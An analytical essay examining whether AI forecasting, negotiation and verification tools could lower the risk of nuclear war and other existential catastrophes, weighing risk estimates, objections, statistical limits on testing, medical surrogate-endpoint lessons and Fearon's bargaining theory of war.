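# Could AI Decision Support Lower the Risk of Nuclear War and Other Existential Catastrophes?

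## The claim and who makes it

Decision support systems give people information, forecasts or recommendations but leave the decision to them. Examples include storm forecasts for harbour masters and displays that show commanders which aircraft are in the air. Some researchers now argue that artificial intelligence could support decisions well enough, and support important enough ones, to make existential catastrophes less likely. Such systems would forecast events, check facts, show the likely results of a choice, or help rivals reach agreements and verify them. Nuclear war is an obvious test of the idea because it would start with somebody's decision, quite possibly made in a hurry and with poor information.

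Two other uses of AI come up in the same discussions. The first is systems that make decisions themselves, such as one with authority to fire a weapon, which replace the person decision support is meant to help. The second is systems that work against a single hazard, such as software that catches attempts to synthesise a pandemic virus, which may save a great many lives without improving anyone's judgement. Arguments for one of these three uses do not carry over to the others. For example, someone could support virus screening but distrust an AI adviser in a war room, or want the adviser but oppose ever letting it fire a weapon.

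### Existential risk and nuclear war

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a catastrophe does not count if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. A nuclear war could therefore kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe, and estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ greatly from estimates of the risk that it would cause an existential catastrophe.

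The best-known estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the same period at about 5%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces his caveat that the numbers are only a guide to the order of magnitude. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at around 3%, and they think it reckless to suppose that the true risk this century is under 1%. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

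*Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the existential risk at around 1 in 10,000, a tenth of Ord's figure. The estimates differ because 80,000 Hours thinks a nuclear war is much less likely to end in existential catastrophe: nearer one large war in a thousand, compared with something like one full-scale war in fifty on Ord's numbers. 80,000 Hours is if anything more pessimistic than Ord about the likelihood of war, and puts the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at roughly 1 in 10.

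Most of that depends on nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that would follow if soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere and blocked the sun. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 fairly small warheads and found that temperatures would fall by 1 to 2ºC. A team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled the same war and found cooling of half a degree at most. 80,000 Hours guesses that the true figure is somewhere in between. It also expects people across much of the southern hemisphere to survive even a very large war, and it cites research by Luisa Rodriguez suggesting that humanity would be fairly likely to survive even if 99.9% of people died.

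The same split appears among forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated risks of this kind, debated them and revised their estimates. Some were superforecasters, people who had ranked among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments. Their median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 0.074%, while the median among the 13 nuclear specialists was 0.55%, more than seven times as high. The two groups were closer on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill over a tenth of humanity, at 4% and 8%. The institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports median estimates for a smaller nuclear catastrophe over a shorter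 period, at least 10 million deaths by 2045, of 5% from experts and 1% from superforecasters.

A few people think even these extinction figures are far too high. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Vasco Grilo estimates the risk at about 6 in a trillion per year. One commenter replied that nobody can be so sure about something so hard to model. Another agreed that direct extinction is very unlikely but thought it was the wrong thing to measure, because a nuclear war could also wreck international cooperation, release hidden stocks of biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship in charge when powerful AI arrives. If that commenter is right, most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect, and its size can't be determined by modeling soot.

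These disagreements affect how valuable a good adviser would be. Suppose better advice prevented one in ten full-scale nuclear wars. By Ord's estimates, the chance of such a war this century would fall from 5% to 4.5%, and existential risk would fall by 1 in 10,000. By the lower estimate from 80,000 Hours, existential risk would fall by only 1 in 100,000. Cutting the chance of a war that might kill billions by half a percentage point would be an enormous benefit, whatever the risk of extinction.

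### What the proponents propose

The fullest statement of the claim is *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt published in March 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. They hold that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, and that it could also supply the means of coping with that risk. Some of the tools they want are epistemic, which means they help people work out what is true and what is coming. These include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning. Others are for coordination. Negotiation software could search for deals that suit every party, verification systems could check that a treaty partner keeps its word, and what they call structured transparency could reveal that someone is building a weapon without exposing everything else about them. They also want tools for single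 hazards, including automated AI safety research and systems that watch for dangerous pathogens.

Only the epistemic and coordination tools are decision support, and even for these the boundary is unclear. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine that sufficiently robust AI systems might one day enforce some treaty provisions, which would go beyond advising.

The rest of their argument is about timing. Markets would probably produce many of these tools eventually, but when AI is improving quickly, a few months could decide whether a tool that lowers a risk exists before the capability that raises it. So they want people to speed up the good tools by collecting the data developers need (such as a record of past decision errors), writing tests that reward the right skills, directing computing power toward them, and removing obstacles to adoption. They conclude that perhaps 30% of people in the existential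 risk field should make this their focus now, and that the share could easily pass half once the tools matter more. That figure covers safety research and pathogen monitoring as well as advice, so someone could agree with it and still doubt that an AI adviser would ever prevent a war.

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (80,000 Hours, September 2025), Zershaaneh Qureshi draws heavily on Forethought's work but recommends a good deal less than Forethought does. Qureshi begins with institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades, reacted badly to early warnings about COVID-19, and rushed into wars that all sides later regretted. Qureshi traces these to misread facts, poor foresight and failures to cooperate, and explains the last with the political scientist James Fearon's account of why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Advanced AI would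 raise the stakes and leave less time to respond, perhaps squeezing a century of change into a decade. Epistemic and coordination tools are meant to help with these weaknesses. But the field is young, nobody is sure which projects would be useful, and some could do harm, so Qureshi would like to see a few hundred thoughtful people working in it for now. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it may be underrating the work and that Forethought is more optimistic.

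Forethought's *Design sketches*, published in February 2026, proposes several tools for strategic awareness. The first makes forecasts on demand. A user types an ordinary question about the future, and the system turns it into precise versions whose answers can later be checked, looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for news, and returns probabilities with an explanation. A second tool helps users explore choices. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer and reason in words) play the people and governments involved while another model acts as referee. After hundreds of runs, the user sees which outcomes were common and where events could have gone differently. The last tool helps users understand current events. It takes a news story, gathers public information about those involved,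 and lists their likely motives.

Forethought acknowledges weaknesses in these tools, and nearly all of them apply to nuclear war. Forecasting systems rely on base rates, the frequency of similar past events, which often help least on the most important questions. Participants in the 2022 tournament could not agree on the base rate for nuclear catastrophe, and one team noted that the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Nobody can check a simulated scenario about 2030 until then, and a biased referee would distort every run. Public information is scarcest where analysts most want it. People may also come to trust the output too much. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience in scenario planning argued that much of the value comes from bringing the right people together to think about the future, and that they may become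 worse at this if a machine hands them four finished options.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes automatic briefings that give someone facing a decision the relevant facts, and "guardian angels" that warn people who are about to do something they may regret. A head of state could plausibly use either in a crisis, though Forethought intends them for a much wider public.

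These writings are mostly about the arrival of advanced AI, so the uses they propose are most specific for risks from AI itself. Forecasts would help people anticipate new capabilities. Negotiation tools could help companies and governments find an alternative to racing one another, and verification could make promises to go slowly believable. Monitoring could show how people use powerful models without the usual intrusion on privacy. For pandemics, the most concrete tools are specific to the hazard, such as those that screen for dangerous synthesis or detect outbreaks early. Decision support could also help make early warnings more credible and advise individuals about their own exposure.

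The nuclear uses require some extrapolation. If two rivals are each preparing for an attack that the other does not intend, an AI forecaster that both trusted could bring their expectations closer together. AI inspectors that could not leak secrets might make an arms treaty acceptable to a military that would never admit foreign officers. 80,000 Hours makes a more direct link in its work on nuclear weapons, noting that better early warning systems could give a state under attack more time and information and so reduce the chance of a mistake.

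### From warning to launch decision

If Russia launches a missile at the United States, an infrared satellite detects its hot exhaust about a minute later, according to Global Zero's timeline (2020). An early warning team in Colorado then has three minutes to decide whether the missile is real (Welna 2017). If the threat looks genuine, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior officers, who describe the attack and the options. The president may choose a prepared war plan, confirm his or her identity with a personal code, and send the order to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command, which carries it out. Nobody else has to agree. All of this must happen before the missile lands, which the Congressional Research Service says takes around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts estimate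 that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. The president can also wait, since American submarines might well survive an attack and could retaliate later.

Congress required a study of those minutes. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) names decision support as one way to relieve the pressure, through better tools for showing a president the critical facts alongside the voice conference. But it does not list such tools among the most important improvements, which include well-prepared advisers, forces and communications that could survive an attack, and better assessment both before a launch and after a strike. An AI forecaster probably has the most room to help with assessment, because signs of an adversary's intentions can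 build up over days, while the final assessment takes minutes. The study also lists causes of miscalculation that extra time would not fix, including groupthink, bad assumptions and information overload. A new stream of machine advice could relieve the overload or add to it. A leader with three minutes to decide and a machine's verdict on the screen also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

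### Three objections

Proponents address the main objections to building these tools. The most obvious is that good forecasts and good negotiation are profitable, so companies will build the tools without help from people who worry about extinction. Qureshi grants that this is partly right but argues that having the tools earlier matters. The technology behind the mRNA vaccines had been proven by the mid-2000s, yet the COVID-19 vaccines came only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Demand is also uneven, since traders will pay for price forecasts but far fewer customers want tools for predicting other things or for thinking about ethics. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes further that strong and lasting boosts will be hard to achieve, that market investment may swamp a charitable project, and that the next generation of models may make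 it pointless. Forethought hopes for a modest head start at a time when it matters.

Nobody has yet shown such a head start for a tool that a government used in a crisis. Forethought guesses that it would range from a few weeks for the most commercial applications to several years for neglected ones. In nuclear command, the obstacle may also be adoption rather than slow engineering. Forethought observes in its strategic-awareness designs that adoption depends on a person or group inside an organisation who will stake their reputation on the new tool. A general seems unlikely to do that for a tool with no record in the situation it is meant for, and extra programmers would not change this.

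Another worry is that work on these tools would speed up dangerous AI. Qureshi replies that a few small projects add almost nothing to the billions already going into the field, that builders can favour safer products such as fact-checkers over tools for strategic planning or persuasion, and that some acceleration might be worth accepting. Forethought considers each application separately. Negotiation software is peripheral to AI progress, so it should have a tiny effect on the overall pace, and could even slow it slightly by drawing talent away from other work. Where an application would speed AI up noticeably, Forethought proposes weighing the benefit of having that application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

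That is a sensible way to set up the comparison, but neither organisation fills in the numbers. The advice to favour safer products also fits some parts of the claim better than others. Forecasting is near the centre of the case for preventing wars, and Qureshi acknowledges that systems that forecast very well might also make AI better at planning, one of the capabilities 80,000 Hours fears most. The two replies are also in some tension. The reply about markets requires proponents' projects to change the date a tool arrives, while this one requires the same projects not to affect the general pace of AI. Both can be true of a narrow product that teaches people little about building stronger models, but that combination is harder to believe of a superhuman forecaster.

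The tools could also be misused, since people who understand the world better and coordinate better are usually better at getting what they want, even when it is bad for everyone else. Qureshi answers that truly malicious actors are uncommon, that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, and that wide access would stop any one group from gaining a dangerous lead. Forethought largely agrees, but it worries that coordination tools could help a small group take and hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats. In its 2026 designs, it adds that if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users will get the best ones. Its best guess is still that the tools would do more good than harm, but it says it should revisit that judgement.

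The reply that malice is rare is weaker for nuclear war than for most things. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so the character of a handful of leaders matters far more than how rare bad intentions are in general. Wide access would mean giving good forecasting tools to adversaries, which few governments would do willingly. Even without malice, a state that predicts its rival's moves more accurately may become confident enough to threaten, though it may instead bargain more sensibly. A rival that sees it buy the tool has to guess which of these will happen.

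## What would have to be shown

Forethought's view that these tools would do more good than harm is a best guess, and it is too broad to test as it stands. For AI advice to make a catastrophe less likely, five things all have to be true:

1. The tool is accurate on the questions that decide the matter.
2. The people who decide use it.
3. Their decisions become better.
4. The chance of catastrophe falls once rivals have responded.
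5. The benefit exceeds the harm that the same tools cause.

If any one of these is false, the claim fails, however good the evidence for the other four.

### Evidence for and against each condition

The best evidence of accuracy would be a long record of answers, recorded before the truth was known, to the kinds of questions a leader faces in a crisis, such as whether a warning is real or whether the other side will back off if given another day. The tool would also have to be more accurate than the leader's own staff, since one that only matched them would add little. Accurate forecasts of elections or oil prices would be weaker evidence, because those events happen often and leave plenty of data. Errors that cluster in unprecedented situations would count heavily against a tool, as would errors that an adversary could cause on purpose, for instance by parking decoy launchers in view of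 the satellites the tool relies on.

Officials can ignore an accurate tool, so it would have to be shown that they use it. Evidence of this would be officials consulting it without prompting, in exercises and in real crises, and sometimes revising their estimates afterwards. A system that nobody opens, or that leaders quote only when it agrees with them, would not meet this condition. Promising technology often fails to meet it. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of social programmes, gives laptops in classrooms and improved cookstoves as examples of inventions that can fail when their backers overlook context, delivery and incentives.

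Heavy use of an AI tool proves little about the quality of decisions made with it. J-PAL warns that data on engagement and technical performance cannot by themselves show whether a tool improves real-world outcomes. Better evidence would come from an experiment that gives the tool to some decision-makers but not others, then scores both groups against known answers. Mistakes that people made only because they followed the tool would count against it. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), a commentary on AI and nuclear crises, gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers reported that people sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and checked only that the target was male. Their account remains largely unverified, but if it is right, people used the tool constantly while adding almost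 no judgement of their own.

A decision can benefit one state and still make the world more dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* notes that better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if governments manage several hazards. One is the erosion of second strike, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that fears losing this ability has a reason to put its missiles on higher alert or fire them early. Evidence for the fourth condition would therefore have to come from both sides of a rivalry. It might include lower alert levels, fewer dangerous incidents, or an agreement the two had previously refused. If a rival responded by adding warheads or shortening its decision time, that would be evidence against the condition.

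The fifth condition concerns harms that arise in other ways. Besides misuse and faster AI progress, which proponents already discuss, a hacker might corrupt the system, and analysts might lose the skill to work without it. A helpful product and a harmful one can easily be closely related. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which experts identified areas where AI might help reduce nuclear risks and saw considerable room for policy to limit the risks from AI in nuclear command.

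### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 40% of the risk of nuclear war runs through misjudgement, meaning mistakes about facts or intentions that good advice could in principle correct. Suppose the tool is right in 50% of those cases, leaders consult it in 50%, and correct advice changes the decision for the better 30% of the time. All four numbers are invented. The fall in risk is then

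0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

That would lower Ord's estimate of the chance of full-scale nuclear war from 5% to 4.85%. Such a cut is well worth having, but it is far smaller than any of the four numbers might suggest. Making the tool right every time would only double the reduction in risk to 6%. A tool that was right in 90% of cases, consulted in 90% and persuasive in 60% would cut the risk by about 19%. Even a perfect adviser could cut it by no more than 40%, the share that comes from misjudgement.

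That 40% could be badly wrong. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 exercise on nuclear risk, thought nuclear escalation was most likely to come from an accident or a response to a false alarm, which suggests that the share is large. But advice cannot stop every accident. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also found extraordinary uncertainty in numerical estimates of escalation, which it attributes mainly to deep disagreement among the people making them, including over which pathways are most likely and how much the initial crisis affects what follows.

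The multiplication also works only if each number is estimated from the cases that remain after the previous step. Leaders may consult the tool least when they have only minutes to decide, which may also be when misjudgement is most likely. Multiplying overall averages would then overstate the benefit.

If misplaced trust, meaning trust in the tool when it is wrong, added 3% to the risk, it would cancel the whole gain. If 10 of every 1,000 crises would end in nuclear war without the tool, a 3% reduction prevents 0.3 of a war on average. But suppose leaders also consult the tool in half of the 990 crises that would have ended peacefully. If bad advice had a 1 in 1,650 chance of turning each of those 495 crises into a war, it would add 0.3 of a war on average and leave the world no safer. Peaceful crises greatly outnumber fatal ones, so even a very rare error in them can outweigh the wars the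 tool prevents.

### Why nobody can test the claim directly

The obvious test would compare the rate of nuclear war with the tool and without it. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for how many observations such a comparison needs in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

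Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of war without the tool and with it. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference when none exists. At the usual 5%, z₁ is 1.960. The value of z₂ depends on the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a difference that does exist. At the usual 80%, z₂ is 0.842.

Suppose the tool halves the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, a far bigger effect than the one in the invented example. The steps are:

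- (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85
- 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.014875
- (0.01 − 0.005)² = 0.000025
- n = 7.85 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

The test needs about 4,700 years of observation with the tool and another 4,700 without it, but the nuclear age has lasted only about 80 years. A slightly different formula in Hickey, Grant and colleagues' *Statistical primer* (2018) gives almost the same answer. The researchers would expect to see about 47 nuclear wars without the tool and 23 with it.

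More realistic assumptions would require a longer test. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the size of an effect quadruples the sample required. For a tool that cut a 1% yearly risk by 3%, each group would need about 1.7 million years of observation. A lower starting risk also lengthens the test. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, or roughly 0.24% a year. Detecting a halving of that risk would take about 19,000 years in each group. If the chance by 2045 were 1%, as the superforecasters estimated, it would take nearly 100,000.

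Splitting the world into smaller units does not help. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, so a researcher could collect 36 observations a year instead of one. But if the same total risk were spread over 36 pairs, each would have a thirty-sixth of it, and the test would still need about 70 wars. The observations are also not independent, since one year of a rivalry looks much like the next. Naqvi and colleagues describe a correction for groups of similar observations, which multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the size of each group and ICC measures how alike its members are. With groups of 20 and a modest ICC of 0.05, the required sample almost doubles. Nobody could assign the tool to states at random, so those that chose it would probably differ in other ways that affect the risk of war.

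### Stand-in measures and the heart-drug trial

When a study cannot reach the sample it needs, Hickey and colleagues suggest, among other options, switching to an outcome that occurs more often. For nuclear war, that means using intermediate outcomes, such as forecast accuracy, in place of one that nobody can measure directly. Suppose that players of a simulated crisis go to war in 30% of games without an AI adviser and 15% with one. The risk halves, as before, but the formula now requires only 118 games in each group because war is more common.

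Medical researchers have long used this shortcut, and they call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as the main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. A trial that measures blood pressure is quicker and cheaper than one that waits for strokes, but a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint and still harm patients.

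The best-known case involves drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra beats were unusually likely to die suddenly, so they reasoned that the drugs must prevent sudden deaths. According to Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, though nobody had run a trial to see whether they saved lives. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by the cardiologist Mike Lauer, many doctors thought such a trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious that the drugs worked.

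The sceptics got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Its investigators enrolled heart attack survivors and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug could suppress their extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded on the stand-in measure. After an average of ten months, Journal Watch (1991) reported, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, against 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The investigators had stopped that part of the trial early, and they could not explain how the drugs killed people.

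Fleming and DeMets set out four ways in which a stand-in can fail, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI advice:

- The stand-in may only accompany the outcome without causing it. Cautious governments might both employ good forecasters and avoid wars, in which case handing good forecasts to a reckless government would change little.
- The treatment may affect only one of several causes. Better forecasts could correct misjudgement and leave every other cause of war untouched.
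- The treatment may work by a route that the stand-in misses. An adviser whose forecasts were mediocre might still help by making a leader pause, and a test of accuracy would overlook the benefit.
- The treatment may do something nobody intended or thought to measure. A rival might take fright at the tool, or its owner might become overconfident.

Fleming and DeMets consider the last of these the most important, and their example of cholesterol treatments shows how it can wipe out a real benefit. Across 50 trials of diets and drugs, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality was 1% higher. A later trial of another cholesterol drug, simvastatin, found a 30% fall in deaths from all causes. Lowering cholesterol was therefore accompanied by fewer deaths overall with simvastatin but not with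 the earlier treatments. Similarly, even if better forecasts from one AI system made crises safer, that would not show that better forecasts from the next system would do the same.

Stand-ins can still be useful despite CAST's result. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* accepts blood pressure as a reliable stand-in for low-dose diuretics, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors went too far in applying CAST's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. A reasonable response is to discount stand-ins without ignoring them. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) reports that trials with a stand-in as their main outcome overestimate treatment benefits by more than 40% compared with trials that measure what matters to patients.

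Medical researchers can also check their stand-ins by running trials that record both the stand-in and the deaths, then seeing whether a treatment's effect on one predicts its effect on the other. Nobody can do this for nuclear war, because it would take the same thousands of years as the direct test, so no trial like CAST would reveal it if better forecasts somehow made war more likely.

### What other evidence can add

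Near misses, such as false alarms that an officer caught in time, are more common than wars and show how people responded to a wrong warning. But fewer near misses does not necessarily mean fewer disasters. In CAST, nonfatal events such as further heart attacks and heart failure were equally common in the drug and placebo groups, so investigators who counted only those events would have concluded that the drugs were harmless.

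Wargames, simulated conflicts in which people or AI systems play the decision-makers, allow tests that are impossible in real crises. Rautenbach recommends experimental versions, with rules simple enough to repeat many times and a single feature that changes between games, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. Running the 118 games per group from the earlier calculation is feasible with this method. Such games could provide a good deal of evidence about whether people use the tool and make better decisions with it, and some evidence about how rivals respond if both sides can see who has it. But players know that nobody will die, and a game that lasts an afternoon cannot reproduce years of arms building. Games played by language models are cheap to run, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, they produce data about the models and not about the human behaviour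 that drives conflict.

Hospitals, cockpits and control rooms offer large numbers of decisions with known results. Researchers can see whether experts follow a machine's correct advice and catch its errors under real pressure, with lives at stake. These fields provide good evidence about whether people use such tools and whether their decisions improve. They provide much less evidence about how rivals would react, since doctors, pilots and operators don't usually face an opponent who changes plans in response to new software.

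Experts can also estimate the effect of a policy directly. Williams and colleagues asked their forecasters about a crisis communication network that would link all the nuclear-armed states and be secure against cyberattack. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. Those figures are a useful benchmark for AI advisers, since a secure network is a much simpler technology. But they are opinions about a network that does not exist, and the disagreements the Carnegie Endowment found apply to them too.

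### Who should have to prove what

Since nobody can prove that a tool lowers the risk of war, governments have to decide how much weaker evidence to accept, and who has to supply it. One camp puts the burden on whoever wants to install the tool. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a review of the literature, calls for careful testing to ensure that the risks of adoption do not outweigh the benefits. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) goes further and lays the basis for a threshold at which states would observe a moratorium on integration. This camp argues that nobody can undo a nuclear war, and that the present arrangements, whatever their faults, have lasted eighty years without one between nuclear powers, while a new tool has no such record.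 CAST supports this camp too, since hundreds of thousands of people took the drugs while those who wanted evidence had to argue for a trial.

The other camp replies that waiting is also dangerous. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of a war during a ten-year wait is almost 10%, and a tool that halved the yearly risk would lower that chance by nearly 5 percentage points. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that growing threats, the volume of sensor data and cybersecurity concerns made AI a necessity, though he also insisted, as TechSpot reported, that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Forethought's argument about timing also supports acting sooner. But the danger of waiting depends on how good the tool is. A tool that cut the yearly risk by 3% would lower the ten-year chance by less than 0.3 of a percentage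 point. Telling the two tools apart requires the evidence that the cautious camp wants.

The burden of proof should probably grow as a tool gets closer to the launch decision. An analyst using an AI forecast in peacetime has weeks to notice a mistake and colleagues who can challenge the forecast, so it seems enough to show that the tool beats existing methods. In a launch conference there may be no time to catch an error, so it makes sense to demand evidence that the tool does no harm before asking how much it helps.

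An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical version of that demand, a ceiling on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. It argues that a human in the loop is not enough protection, because errors can spread undetected through complex systems and machines can outpace the people supervising them. Nobody could check whether a system meets such a ceiling by waiting for launches. Engineers face the same problem with reactor meltdowns and estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators.

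Testers would find that harder with an adviser. In the invented example, an error rate of 1 in 1,650 cancelled the benefit. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, they would need nearly 5,000 test crises without a failure. Software could run that many in a day, but misplaced trust shows up only when people use the tool, and no government is likely to put its senior officials through 5,000 test crises.

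## Theory: which causes of war better advice could remove

Nobody knows how much of the risk of nuclear war comes from misjudgement. But political scientists have a theory of why wars start, which helps separate the causes that better information could remove from those it would not affect or would make worse.

### Why a deal should always exist

Two sides could avoid the deaths and expense of a war by agreeing beforehand to the settlement it would end in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from reaching a settlement they both preferred, not only that a leader expected to gain from fighting.

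His model has two states, A and B, that dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The costs of war are cA for A and cB for B, in the same units as the prize.

- A expects p − cA from war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that.
- B expects 1 − p − cB from war, so it prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + cB.

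The settlements between p − cA and p + cB form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a range exists whenever war costs anything. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and war would cost each side 0.1. A then expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

The argument assumes that leaders do not like gambles in which they could lose everything, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. It also treats each state as a single person, which leaves out leaders who start wars to protect their own positions and may benefit even if their country loses. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* applies the bargaining model to forecasting software, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that such a leader could receive a perfectly accurate forecast and go to war anyway.

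If a deal always exists, something must stop rational states from reaching it. Fearon finds three possible obstacles: private information that states have a motive to lie about, commitment problems, and stakes that cannot be divided. He thinks the last is rare. For example, France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, but in principle the two candidates could have taken turns. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, and a coin toss would settle most of them if each side trusted the other to honour the result. Negotiation software might find side payments and trades across issues that diplomats had overlooked, but negotiations seldom fail for lack of ideas. Even a well-designed plan for alternating kings would have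 been unworkable in Spanish politics.

### Secrets and bluffing

Now suppose B believes that A would win with probability only 0.3. B then expects 0.6 from war and will concede at most 0.4, while A still insists on more than 0.5. No split satisfies both, so they fight, even though any split giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 would still leave both better off on average than war. If both sides trusted a forecast of 0.6, they could agree on one of those splits.

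The forecast could make a deal possible even if the two sides still disagreed somewhat. The bargaining range disappears only when their estimates differ by more than the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 here, so moving B's estimate from 0.3 to 0.45 would allow a deal between 0.5 and 0.55. The forecast could also help if it were wrong. If the true figure is 0.6 but both sides accept a forecast of 0.5, they can settle anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For this cause of war, shared trust in the forecast matters more than its accuracy, and one side is unlikely to trust a forecast from the other's intelligence service.

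Sometimes states disagree because wars are hard to predict, and two competent staffs draw different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon finds this entirely plausible but sets it aside, since he wants to explain wars between perfectly rational states. AI is probably best suited to this kind of disagreement, because neither side would have to reveal anything. They would only have to put the same public evidence through a system that neither controlled.

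Secrets are a harder cause of war for better advice to remove. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians had refused to make real concessions to a country they thought would not dare to fight. Japan could not easily correct them, because they had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

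An AI mediator might overcome both difficulties. Suppose the two governments had let a sealed system inspect their forces and plans, report a single number, and delete everything else. Forethought's structured transparency is roughly this idea. Russia would not have had to take Japan's word, and it would not have seen Japan's plan. But Russia could still have learned a good deal from that number. Russian generals who learned that they faced an even fight might have advised the Tsar to compromise, or they might have sent more troops east and played for time.

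A mediator that relied on what each side told it would be weaker still. In the first example, A's true limit is 0.5 and B's is 0.7, so a mediator that split the difference would propose 0.6. B could get a better deal by claiming a limit of 0.55, and A by claiming 0.65. If both did so, their claims would not overlap and the mediator would report that no deal existed. Fearon suggests that such bluffing is harder to overcome when the range is narrow.

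States can also agree on each side's chance of winning and still fight, because neither knows how much the other minds the cost. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6 and its cost still 0.1, but B's cost is either 0.1 (tough) or 0.4 (reluctant), and A cannot tell which. If A demands 0.7, B gives in either way. If A demands everything, a reluctant B gives in, but a tough B fights, and war is worth 0.5 to A on average. When the two types are equally likely, demanding everything is worth 0.75 to A on average, which is more than 0.7, so A demands everything and accepts a 50% risk of war.

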